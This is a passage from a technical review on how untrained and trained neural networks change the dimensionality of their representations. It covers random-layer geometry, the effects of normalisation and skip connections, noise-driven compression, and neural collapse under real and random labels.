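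This problem does not affect the participation ratio or the channel effective rank, which describe how variance is spread and can rise or fall freely. Neighbour estimates can still show a difference in geometry at a stated scale, but even with equal settings they may not measure the same thing before and after training. In a sample with many classes, an image's neighbours in an untrained network may come mostly from other classes, while training brings images of the same class together. The estimate would then describe the whole collection before training and the variation within a class afterwards.

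## What a random untrained network does to dimension

The untrained network that serves as a baseline for a trained one also changes the geometry of the images it receives, even though its weights don't depend on the labels. These changes are fairly predictable. Wide random layers nearly preserve the distances between similar inputs. The nonlinear function spreads variance into new directions, and many layers in sequence can push all inputs towards one common direction. An untrained network's representations can therefore look simpler or more complex than the original images, depending on its architecture and on how we measure dimension.

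### Distances mostly survive

In a layer without a nonlinear function, each unit multiplies the input by its own random Gaussian weights. The squared output of one unit is a very noisy estimate of the input's squared length, but averaging over $n$ units reduces the typical relative error to about $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 2% for 4,096 units. The same holds for the difference between two inputs, so the layer roughly preserves the distance between them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma makes this precise, and *Why Neural Networks Work* (2022) cites it as the theoretical support for compressing data with random projections.

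An error of 2% in squared distance is about 1% in distance. This is harmless for most purposes, but it matters when estimating a high dimension from nearest-neighbour distances. In 100 dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is only about 1% farther away than its nearest, so a random layer of this width could easily swap them.

ReLU removes some of the difference between two inputs. If both have length 1, the angle between them is $\theta$, and the weights preserve length on average, the expected squared distance after the layer is

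$$\|x-y\|^2 - 2\psi(\theta),\qquad \psi(\theta)=\frac{\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Very similar inputs keep almost all of their distance. Perpendicular inputs end up 17% closer together, and opposite inputs 29% closer.

Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) wrote this formula with a plus sign in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*. They concluded that random layers shrink the distance between two inputs most when the angle between them is small, which would tighten each class before any training. Gulcu and Güngör (2019) found the sign error in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* and showed that random layers shrink the distance most when the angle is large. If images of different classes are farther apart in angle than images of the same class, a random layer pulls the classes together faster than it tightens them. Giryes and colleagues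 also concluded that random layers barely raise the dimension of low-dimensional data. They measured dimension by the average width of the data in a random direction, but their conclusion agrees with the proof that the true dimension can't rise.

### Random features spread the variance

The output of a linear layer can't vary in more independent directions than its input, however wide the layer is. Applying a nonlinear function to the output removes this limit. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) describes raising the dimension as the purpose of random networks, in brains as well as computers. With $N$ inputs and $M$ hidden units, it puts the dimension after the nonlinear function between $N$ and $M$.

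The points $(\cos t, \sin t)$ on a circle show how much this depends on the measure. A ReLU unit whose random weights point in direction $\phi$ outputs, up to scale,

$$\max(0,\cos(t-\phi)) = \frac{1}{\pi}+\frac{1}{2}\cos(t-\phi)+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2(t-\phi)-\cdots$$

Each unit has a different $\phi$, so the rank can rise from 2 to the number of units. But the first harmonic, which is the original circle, still has 84% of the variance. The participation ratio after centring therefore rises only from 2 to about 2.7, and the intrinsic dimension stays at 1.

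Other nonlinear functions can expand the data much more. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) uses random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs. Every output has length 1, and the inner product of two outputs is approximately $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets the scale. Two inputs $3\sigma$ apart have outputs with an inner product of about 0.01, so the outputs are nearly perpendicular. If $\sigma$ is small enough, all the outputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, and the participation ratio approaches the number of inputs, whatever the data are.

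### The cosine map

With ReLU, random layers bring directions together. Take two inputs of length 1 whose angle $\theta$ has cosine $c$. A unit's response to them depends only on the part of its weight vector that lies in the plane through both inputs, and this part points in a uniformly random direction. The unit responds to both inputs only if that direction is within 90° of each, which leaves an arc of width $\pi-\theta$. For weights of variance 1, the average product of the two responses is

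$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2-\theta}\cos\alpha\,\cos(\alpha+\theta)\,d\alpha=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

The average squared response to one input is $1/2$, because ReLU removes half of a symmetric distribution. Dividing by it gives the new cosine in a very wide layer:

$$c'=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)}{\pi}.$$

Doubling the variance of the weights compensates for the halving, so the average squared length stays the same from layer to layer.

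The cosine between perpendicular inputs starts at $c=0$ and rises to 0.318 after one layer, 0.494 after two, 0.605 after three, and 0.872 after ten. The increase $c'-c$ equals $\psi(\theta)$, which is positive for every angle above zero, so the cosine keeps rising towards 1. Opposite inputs start at $-1$ and reach 0 after one layer because ReLU outputs are never negative. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) calls the rise in the average cosine an unavoidable problem for deep models of this kind.

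### One preprocessing choice

Suppose 100 inputs of equal length are all perpendicular to one another. After any number of wide random layers, every pair still has the same cosine $c$. The matrix of their inner products has one eigenvalue of $1+99c$ and 99 eigenvalues of $1-c$, so without centring the participation ratio is

$$\frac{100^2}{(1+99c)^2+99(1-c)^2}=\frac{100}{1+99c^2}.$$

Centring removes the large eigenvalue and leaves 99 equal ones.

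| Random layers | Cosine | Participation ratio, uncentred | Participation ratio, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 9.1 | 99 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 4.0 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 2.7 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 1.3 | 99 |

The network seems to collapse the data almost to a line if we don't centre the data, and to have no effect on dimension if we do. The large eigenvalue in the uncentred case comes from an offset that all inputs share. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) describes the same effect for single units. In a fixed random network, the deeper a unit is, the less its activation varies from input to input, although it still varies a great deal from one random network to another. Each deep unit therefore has its own nearly constant level, which centring removes by subtracting the average point.

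In this example the centred value couldn't grow, because 100 points can't span more than 99 directions. For a very large sample spread evenly over a sphere in 50 dimensions, the participation ratio starts at 50. Under the cosine map, the centred value rises to about 92 after one layer and 137 after two, while the uncentred value falls to about 9 and then 4. The centred figures fit the high channel effective ranks that Whittaker and colleagues found in untrained fluid classifiers, although those networks were convolutional and had skip connections.

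Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension don't depend on centring, but the cosine map affects them too. For small angles, each layer adds about $1/(3\pi)\approx0.106$ to $1/\theta$. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at angles of 0.50 and 0.55 radians, the second is 10% farther away than the first. After 16 layers, it is only about 5% farther. The average gap is about 10% in 11 dimensions and 5% in 20, so the map should raise the estimate. However, measured estimates stayed flat in an untrained VGG-16 and fell in an untrained ResNet-152.

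One possible reason is that photographs differ in contrast, and so in the length of their input vectors, as well as in direction. Doubling the length of an input to a ReLU network without biases (constants added to each unit's input) doubles the length of the output, so differences in length persist while the angles between points shrink. Length then accounts for a growing share of the distance between points, which would lower the estimated dimension.

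### Width and the luck of the draw

The cosine map is exact only for infinitely wide layers. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, worked out what happens at finite width $n$. For small angles, the average change in one layer is

$$\ln\sin^2\theta' \approx \ln\sin^2\theta-\frac{2}{3\pi}\theta-\frac{2}{n}.$$

At an angle of 0.1 radians and a width of 256, the middle term is 0.021 and the last is 0.008, so finite width increases the shrinkage by more than a third. As the angle falls, the middle term approaches zero while the last stays the same, so the angle shrinks exponentially with depth. Under the infinite-width theory, it would fall only in proportion to one over the number of layers. Simulations of 5,000 random networks matched the finite-width formula.

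The result also varies from one set of random weights to the next. By Jakub and Nica's formula, the variance of $\ln\sin^2\theta$ grows by about $8/n$ per layer. After 30 layers of width 256, the angle between the same two inputs typically differs by a factor of about 1.6 between networks. The overall size of the activations also varies. An exact formula in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) implies that, after eight layers of width 64, the variance of a unit's input has a standard deviation across networks of about 90% of its mean. A single narrow, deep untrained network is therefore a poor baseline, and an average over several would be safer.

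A network that starts out collapsed may also train worse. Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures for one epoch on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each. Architectures with smaller predicted initial angles tended to be less accurate after training. They also differed in depth and width, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the angle, and accuracy after one epoch is weak evidence of accuracy after longer training.

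### Weight scale, normalisation and skip connections

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a constant rescales every activation but doesn't change the cosines, so the initial weight scale has no effect on the participation ratio. The usual scale only keeps activations from exploding or vanishing. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) confirms that inputs end up perfectly correlated even at this scale. Adding random noise to the units, as the training method dropout does, makes the cosine level off below 1. Biases raise the cosine, since they are the same for every input and add to the shared offset. Weight scale matters for S-shaped functions, where large enough weights can drive similar inputs apart.

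Normalisation can reverse the convergence altogether. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) shows that, with a normalising step after each ReLU, any two inputs that don't lie on the same line become nearly perpendicular within a few layers. To see why, suppose the step subtracts each input's average over the units and then restores its length. In a wide layer the cosine map becomes

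$$c'=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)-1}{\pi-1}.$$

Two inputs with a cosine of 0.5 now go to 0.43 and then 0.36, where the plain map takes them to 0.61 and 0.68.

Batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use, subtracts each unit's average over a batch of inputs. This centres the cloud inside the network, but the next ReLU adds an offset again. An uncentred participation ratio can therefore change about tenfold across a single ReLU.

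Skip connections slow the convergence. A residual block adds its input to the output of a random branch. If the branch ends in a random linear layer and its output is as long as the input, the new cosine is the average of $c$ and $c'$. Perpendicular inputs then have cosines of 0.159, 0.281 and 0.376 after one, two and three blocks, compared with 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605 in a plain network. If each of $L$ blocks contributes only a fraction $1/L$ of the squared length, the final cosine stays near 0.25 however large $L$ is. A deep residual network can therefore avoid the collapse that occurs in a plain network of the same depth.

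### Attention and rank collapse

Self-attention causes a different kind of collapse. It replaces the vector at each position of a text or image with a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, which makes the vectors more alike. When the random parameters are modest in size, the averaging weights are nearly equal, so all positions receive nearly the same average. The matrix with one row per position then approaches rank one, an effect called rank collapse.

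In pure attention, with no skip connections or other layers, the collapse speeds up. Once the positions differ by only a small amount $\epsilon$, their differences after the next layer are proportional to $\epsilon^3$. The small difference enters three times, through the position being updated, the positions it is compared with, and the vectors being averaged. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and $10^{-9}$ after two. A skip connection prevents this because it passes the original differences on to the next layer.

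Rank collapse describes similarity between positions within one input, whereas most studies compute the participation ratio across inputs, with one vector for each. Even if every position in a passage holds the passage's average vector, passages with different averages remain distinct. But averages over many random word vectors may be very similar, so a shared offset can dominate here too. That similarity doesn't determine how many directions remain after centring.

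### Classes that a random layer can separate

Random features can also make classes easier to separate. In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026), each of two classes fills an $r$-dimensional subspace through the origin. In the simplest case, the classes are two crossing lines in the plane, which no straight line can separate. Suppose they are the two diagonals. If each unit squares a random combination $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, its output contains the product $x_1x_2$, which is positive on one diagonal and negative on the other.

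Xu and colleagues prove that a layer of such units makes the two classes linearly separable with high probability if its width is at least of the order

$$\frac{r^3}{\sin^2\theta_{\min}}\log\frac{r}{\delta},$$

where $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest angle between the subspaces and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The proof gives each unit a vote of $+1$ or $-1$, depending on which subspace its random weights lean towards. The required width depends on the dimension of the classes and not on the number of pixels. For classes of about ten dimensions it is of the order of 1,000 units, while earlier results for arbitrary classes required widths that grow exponentially with the dimension.

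Their experiments support this where the assumptions nearly hold. They first trained a ResNet-18 to place the ten CIFAR-10 classes in nearly perpendicular subspaces of about ten dimensions each. A random layer on top of these representations then let a linear classifier reach about 99% accuracy on both training and test images, but the ResNet had already largely separated the classes.

The evidence from raw images is weaker. With roughly 2,000 to 4,000 random features, the classifier got nearly all of 10,000 FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10 images right, but it had trained on those images. Some of this success could be memorisation, since a linear classifier with 4,096 features can typically fit even random two-class labels for about 8,000 points. Even so, the linear separability of a layer's training images does not prove that the network has learned useful features. In Xu and colleagues' synthetic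 data, classes that were separable at random initialisation stayed separable throughout training.

### Random networks next to brains and vision models

Neuroscientists have often taken the low dimension of brain activity as a sign of specially organised wiring. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, tested this idea using a network of 800 units with random connections in both directions. They compared its participation ratio with that of recordings from the motor areas of monkeys reaching for one of eight targets. The two differed over very short time windows, but over longer ones the random network's dimension could be as low as the monkeys'.

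The match is weaker evidence for random wiring than it sounds, because the recordings are short. If $D$ is the participation ratio over unlimited time, $T$ the length of the recording and $\tau$ the time over which activity stays correlated with itself, their approximation can be written as

$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac{1}{D}+\frac{\tau}{T}.$$

This is the same small-sample bias that Chun and colleagues described, with $T/\tau$ as the number of independent samples. A reach lasts about one second and $\tau$ is about a tenth of a second, so one reach gives only about ten samples. A true dimension of 50 would then be measured as 8.3, and one of 200 as 9.5. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current recordings can't distinguish random from structured wiring by dimension alone. They suggest comparing the orientation of the activity cloud between two behaviours, which should depend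 more on the wiring.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used untrained networks as a control for 162 trained vision models. They showed each model 22,248 photographs of objects, measured how similarly it represented each pair, and broke the similarities down into 50 factors. They call these factors dimensions, but they fixed the number in advance, so it isn't an effective dimension. Each factor has a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently it reappears in other models.

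Factors from trained models scored 0.196 on average. Those from untrained versions of the 79 distinct architectures scored 0.047 when compared with the trained models, little more than the 0.030 for pure noise. But when Mahner and colleagues compared the untrained networks with one another, the score was 0.223. Untrained networks therefore share factors with one another about as much as trained ones do, but the factors are different. The cosine map may explain this, because in a wide random network the similarity of two outputs depends almost entirely on the similarity of the two inputs, so different random weights give nearly the same output similarities.

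The factors of untrained networks were also much worse at predicting activity in the macaque visual cortex, with an average correlation of 0.162, compared with 0.355 for trained models. In predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, untrained networks were right 35.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for trained networks and 33.3% for guessing. Random networks have their own geometry, but training produces most of the resemblance between vision models and biological vision.

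### A curve that training barely changes

An untrained baseline can also reveal what a measure responds to. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a small network stores individual training examples or learns features that many examples share. They gave each training example a dimensionality. For example $i$, with activations $h_i$, it can be written as

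$$D_i=\frac{\|h_i\|^4}{\sum_j(h_i\cdot h_j)^2}.$$

An example with a direction to itself has dimensionality $D_i=1$. In a network with two hidden units and a small training set of $T$ examples, the activations formed a regular polygon, and each example had $D_i=2/T$.

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, proposed a variant called maximal data dimensionality, or $D^*$. Instead of using the example's own direction, it searches for the direction $v$ that singles the example out best:

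$$D_i^*=\max_v\frac{(v\cdot h_i)^2}{\sum_j(v\cdot h_j)^2}.$$

A high value is supposed to mean that the network has memorised the example, and a middling one that it represents the example by shared features. The sorted values for a small classifier trained on MNIST seem to fit this reading, with a few odd-looking digits at the top and many ordinary ones in the middle. The curve looks nearly the same when the weights are still random, and the images come in nearly the same order, even though an untrained network can't have memorised anything.

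Part of the explanation is algebraic. The values of $D^*$ always add up to the rank of the activations, which is usually the number of units that ever respond. With 100 such units and 5,000 images, the average is 0.02 both before and after training. Any reversible linear mixing of the units also leaves every value unchanged, so training could strengthen one direction a hundredfold without changing $D^*$. Only the way the fixed total is divided among the images can vary, and on MNIST this seems to depend mostly on how unusual each digit looks. For example, thickly drawn digits get high values when the inputs aren't normalised. A high $D^*$ in a trained classifier may therefore reflect the image more than what the network has learned.

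## How training lowers or raises dimension

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so it is hard to tell how much of a layer's dimension comes from the images and how much from training. Farrell (2020), in *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods*, used artificial data with a chosen dimension instead. With the same rule for assigning labels, training lowered the participation ratio when the inputs had many dimensions and raised it in the early layers when they had only two.

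### Sixty clusters with two labels

Each dataset consisted of 60 small, round clusters of points at random positions. Thirty clusters, chosen at random, belonged to one class and the rest to the other. The clusters lay either in a space with as many dimensions as each layer had units or in a plane. The network had ten hidden layers, and its initial weights copied each layer's input to the next, so its representations before training stayed close to the data, without the distortions of random weights.

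When the inputs had many dimensions, a flat boundary already separated the two classes, so the task didn't require the hidden layers to change anything. After training, the participation ratio still fell from layer to layer, as clusters with the same label moved together and the two classes moved apart. When the inputs lay in a plane, separating the classes required a curved boundary, and the participation ratio rose before it fell. The height and position of the peak varied with the training settings, and final accuracy ranged from about 90% to nearly 100%.

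Farrell also trained a linear classifier on the activations for 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%. For high-dimensional inputs, the classifier did poorly on the untrained network's activations but was always right at the last hidden layer of the trained network. The labels are random, so the position of a cluster the network hasn't seen doesn't indicate its class. The network must have seen all 60 clusters in its own training and learned to put those with the same label in the same place. The result therefore doesn't show that a low dimension helps with new data.

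Farrell repeated the experiment with recurrent networks, whose 200 units feed their activity back to one another, so each time step acts like a layer. The network received an input for one step and answered at step 10. Sixty random points in 200 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 46, and trained networks reduced the ratio well below that by step 10.

For inputs drawn from a plane, the result depended on the initial weights. Strong weights make a recurrent network chaotic, so small differences in its state grow over time. A strongly chaotic network raised the participation ratio until about step 7, lowered it by step 10, and classified almost perfectly. A network near the threshold of chaos expanded the inputs much less and made more mistakes. When only two of the 200 units received the input, the median accuracy of the network near the threshold stayed at about 75%, while the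 chaotic network was still nearly perfect. Training could use an expansion that chaos provided but had trouble producing one itself. Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks*, later described this line of work as a balance between compression and expansion.

The inputs that needed a curved boundary had a participation ratio of about 2, while those that needed only a flat boundary had a ratio of about 46. Representations in early layers and at early time steps stay close to the inputs, so using their dimension to rank the two tasks by difficulty would put the tasks in the wrong order.

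### Image classifiers at two scales

Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar rise and fall in image classifiers. They trained a convolutional network on FashionMNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, then measured the dimension of one class at a time, using TwoNN for local dimension. For global dimension, they linked each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measured distances along the links, and took the dimension of the sphere whose distances had the most similar distribution.

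In the FashionMNIST network, training raised both estimates in the early layers and lowered both in the late ones. In the ResNet, the local estimate changed in the same way, but the global estimate rose in every layer, so training lowered the dimension of the last layers at the scale of nearest neighbours and raised it at the scale of typical distances. Before training, the ResNet's local estimate climbed almost steadily with depth, whereas TwoNN had stayed flat in an untrained VGG-16 and Gride had fallen in an untrained ResNet-152.

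Doubling the number of units in each layer of the FashionMNIST network barely changed either estimate. More surprisingly, the estimates also barely changed when the ResNet was trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten and a far higher classification error rate. Farrell found the same for the participation ratio in VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16. If dimension measured difficulty, it should have been clearly higher for CIFAR-100.

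Farrell also tried to raise the dimension of VGG-11 directly. The participation ratio is a smooth function of the weights, so gradient descent can increase it. Farrell did this before training the network on any labels, and the ratio rose well above its usual trained level. One epoch of ordinary training erased the increase, and the dimension then slowly climbed back to the usual level. The network ended up no more accurate than one trained without this step, so the extra directions apparently did not help.

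### Noise that removes irrelevant variation

It isn't obvious why training should compress inputs that a linear classifier can already separate. Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that noise in the weight updates is the cause. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each update from a small random batch of examples, so the weights fluctuate around the path they would follow if every update used the whole training set.

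Suppose the hidden activations vary in one direction that predicts the label and in another that doesn't. At first, the output doesn't depend on the second direction, so the gradient doesn't change the variation along it. Then a random batch shifts the output weights slightly, and the irrelevant variation starts to affect the output. This causes errors, so the next update reduces that variation in the hidden layer. An opposite shift also leads to a reduction, so the reductions add up even though the shifts cancel out.

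In a simplified version of this argument, the output is $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the vector of hidden activations, and random noise $\sigma\xi$ disturbs the output weights $w$. For a target $y$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-(w+\sigma\xi)\cdot h)^2\big]=(y-w\cdot h)^2+\sigma^2\|h\|^2.$$

The noise adds a penalty on the squared length of the activations. Recanatesi and colleagues write its sum over all inputs as $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(C)$, with $C=\sum hh^\top$. Shrinking every activation equally would not change the participation ratio, but the first term limits shrinkage along $w$ and nothing limits it in the other directions, so the ratio falls.

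For example, suppose $w=(1,0)$, the first coordinate of $h$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the class, and the second is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The participation ratio is initially 2. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent on the activations multiplies the second coordinate by 0.998. After 1,000 steps, 13.5% of it is left, the first coordinate has settled at 0.99, and the participation ratio has fallen to 1.04. If the second coordinate had been needed to tell the classes apart, removing it would have increased the error, and training would have kept it.

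This calculation assumes constant noise, whereas real gradient noise dies down as the errors shrink. Farrell therefore worked out two actual steps of SGD, for a linear network with one output and one example per batch. Under some further simplifying assumptions, the part of unit $j$'s activation that doesn't affect the output shrinks on average by the factor

$$1-\gamma^3\sigma_x^4\langle e^2\rangle\big(w_j^2+\|r\|^2\big),$$

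where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\sigma_x^2$ the variance of the inputs, $e$ the error, $w_j$ the unit's input weight and $r$ the vector of output weights. With $\gamma=0.01$ and all the other quantities equal to 1, the activation loses two millionths of its size every two steps. Halving it would take about 700,000 steps, and the errors would normally be tiny long before that.

That may be why Farrell found no significant compression with plain SGD. Compression did appear with RMSprop and Adam, training methods that take relatively larger steps for weights whose recent gradients were small. These larger steps may keep the weights jittering after the errors have fallen.

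Farrell also compared updates from the whole training set with updates from one example at a time. In most settings, only the single-example networks ended up with a low dimension, even though the whole-set networks had a lower loss after the same number of updates. The exception was a network with tanh units and a cross-entropy loss. Tanh activations stay between $-1$ and $1$, and cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's score rises above the others. This network compressed its inputs with either kind of update, probably because training drove its units to their limits.

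Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, list that combination as one cause of compression, alongside noisy training and weight decay. They tested noise by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with dropout, which silences random units. More dropout reduced distances within classes relative to distances between them, even for test images. Recanatesi and colleagues added noise directly to the weights of a seven-layer network during training, and the network's dimension fell further than with ordinary training. Both experiments changed the noise but kept the same images and labels, so a difference in dimension between two networks may come from their training settings.

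### Large and small initial weights

In lazy training, a network's hidden activations stay close to their random starting point, and the network learns mainly by adjusting how it combines them at the output. In rich training, the activations change to reflect the task. The size of the initial weights strongly influences which of these happens.

In a network with a single hidden unit, let the activation be $wx$ and the output $awx$. Both weights start at $s$, and training has to raise the output for $x=1$ by 1. If the weights stay equal, both must reach $\sqrt{s^2+1}$. Starting from 10, they end at about 10.05, so the hidden activation grows by only 0.5%. Starting from 0.1, they end at about 1.005, so the activation grows tenfold.

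In a wide layer, this difference alone can determine the participation ratio. Suppose the random weights give 100 directions a variance of $s^2$ each, and training adds a variance of 1 along one of them. The participation ratio is 100 before training, whatever $s$ is. After training, it is 99 for $s=1$, 3.9 for $s=0.1$ and 1.02 for $s=0.01$. Training adds the same variance in each case and removes none. A large drop in participation ratio can therefore just mean that the network started with small weights.

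Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, multiplied all the initial weights of small recurrent networks by a factor between 0.001 and 2. They then trained the networks to predict positions on a dial from pictures of plants, each represented by its own input unit. The number of components needed for 99% of the variance fell sharply as the initial weights got smaller, yet networks at every scale reached high accuracy on each new task. With a dozen plants, the count could never exceed 11. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension on behaviour, because the initial scale also affects how training proceeds, but it does show that networks can solve the same task about equally well with quite different dimensions.

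The change from lazy to rich learning can be sudden. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* controls the amount of feature learning with a single parameter and finds an abrupt transition to low-dimensional activity.

According to Farrell and colleagues, switching from RMSprop to plain SGD made the recurrent network solve the cluster task through lazy training. The data already allowed a linear solution, so adjusting the output weights was enough.

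### Neural collapse

A network's last hidden layer keeps changing after the network classifies every training image correctly. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described these changes and named them neural collapse. The activations of each class gather around their average, and the class averages move until they are all equally far apart. The final classifier's weights line up with these averages, so the network in effect picks the class whose average is nearest.

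If the classes have equally many examples, this end state has a fixed participation ratio. Subtract the overall average, and scale the $K$ class averages to length 1. They form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle, and their inner products are

$$M^\top M=\frac{K}{K-1}\Big(I-\frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big),$$

where the columns of $M$ are the class averages and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This matrix has $K-1$ equal eigenvalues, plus a zero because the averages add up to zero. The covariance matrix of the fully collapsed activations has the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a common factor $\lambda$, so

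$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big((K-1)\lambda\big)^2}{(K-1)\lambda^2}=K-1.$$

Collapse brings the participation ratio to $K-1$ for a task with $K$ classes, so any two-class task ends at 1 and any ten-class task at 9, whatever the images show. The effective rank has the same limits. Collapse can also raise the participation ratio if the layer starts below $K-1$, which is 999 for a task with 1,000 classes.

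*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) explains why collapse doesn't depend on the images. It treats the last hidden layer's activations as numbers that training can choose freely, assuming that a large enough network can map any image to any activations. With cross-entropy, weight decay, balanced classes and more units than classes, it proves that every global minimum is fully collapsed and that there are no other local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. In its experiments, ResNet-18 networks collapsed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with all three training methods tested. Comparable networks had test accuracies of 99.6% on MNIST and 78.4% on CIFAR-10, but the participation ratio should approach 9 for both.

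Collapse is never quite complete, and the small variance that remains matters because it is spread over so many directions. Suppose a layer with 512 units is trained on ten classes, and the nine directions between classes each have an eigenvalue of 1, while the other 503 all have the same smaller eigenvalue.

| Other eigenvalues | Share of variance within classes | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
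| 0.1 | 85% | 251 |
| 0.01 | 36% | 22 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | 9.1 |

Two networks with participation ratios of 22 and 10 may differ only in how long they have trained. If one dataset takes longer to fit, its network will be at an earlier stage after the same number of epochs, so its participation ratio will be higher. Ranking datasets by participation ratio could then match their difficulty because of when the ratio was measured, and the ranking could disappear with longer training.

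Unequal class sizes also change the limit. If three equally spaced, collapsed classes make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the sample, the participation ratio is 1.71 instead of 2. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) shows that depth can qualitatively change how training converges, so the simplex may not be the end state of every deep network. Ten class averages spaced evenly around a circle would still allow perfect linear classification, with a participation ratio of 2.

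Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, give an example of classification with fewer than $K-1$ directions. They projected the 768 final activations of a 100-class vision transformer onto 64 random directions and trained a new linear classifier on those projections. Accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.3%, although a full simplex would need 99 directions. The layer's participation ratio may therefore be higher than classification requires.

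### Memorised labels

If training can place each image anywhere, then in theory memorised random labels should produce the same collapse as real ones. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* tested this by training ResNet-18 and four-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The wider networks memorised more of the labels and collapsed further. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, cite an earlier experiment with the same outcome and conclude that collapse does not indicate whether a network will do well on new images.

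Yet Ansuini and colleagues found that the TwoNN dimension estimate rose towards the output of a network that had memorised random MNIST labels, and Janik and Witaszczyk found their highest channel effective ranks in networks that had memorised CIFAR-10. Memorisation seems to produce low dimension in some cases and high dimension in others.

The choice of estimator could explain the MNIST result. Once the classes have separated, TwoNN mostly measures variation within each class, and its estimate stays the same if a class shrinks equally in every direction. The participation ratio can therefore approach 9 while the TwoNN estimate doesn't change. With random labels, each class also contains every kind of digit, so more variation may remain within it than with real labels. Even the estimate of nearly ten at the output is compatible with full collapse.

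This can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because channel effective rank is based on variance, like the participation ratio. The layer measured is a more likely reason. In a ResNet, the channel averages in the last hidden layer collapse, but Janik and Witaszczyk measured activations at separate positions, before this averaging. These activations can vary a great deal from position to position even when the averages are identical for every image in a class.

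Layers further from the output are also less likely to have collapsed when the labels are random. Galanti and colleagues classified training images by their nearest class average at each layer, and recorded the first layer where this worked almost without error. This layer came later when more of the labels were random. A layer that fails the test can't have collapsed, because in a collapsed layer each image sits on its own class average. Passing doesn't show that a layer has collapsed, since widely scattered classes can pass too.

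Weight decay and training length may add to the difference. Janik and Witaszczyk used no weight decay in their random-label runs, but the collapse theorem assumes it. Collapse continues after the network fits the labels, so a measurement soon after memorisation could still give a participation ratio of 22 or more for ten classes.

Even in the last hidden layer, memorisation can work against collapse if the network's capacity is limited. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) found in *Memorization-Dilation* that memorising wrongly labelled examples spreads the classes out again. Their model drops the assumption that a network can map each image to any representation. Their finding fits the weaker collapse of the narrow networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels.

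Experiments with "random labels" also differ in ways that could affect the outcome. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that a truly random label is sometimes correct. If the experimenter excludes the correct label, the label "ship" reveals that the picture doesn't show a ship. With ten classes, this is only about 0.15 bits per image, but it gives the network something to learn besides the individual pictures. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) notes that the standard experiments leave out data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping common in ordinary training. With augmentation, a network has to give many versions of a picture the same arbitrary label, so it can't simply memorise one exact set of pixels.

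A single experiment could test most of these explanations. It would train a wide ResNet with weight decay on random labels, continue well past perfect memorisation, and compute the participation ratio and TwoNN at every layer throughout training. If the choice of estimator and layer is the right explanation, the participation ratio should approach 9 after the final averaging and stay higher in earlier layers, while TwoNN could remain high throughout.

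## A theory linking dimension to linear separability

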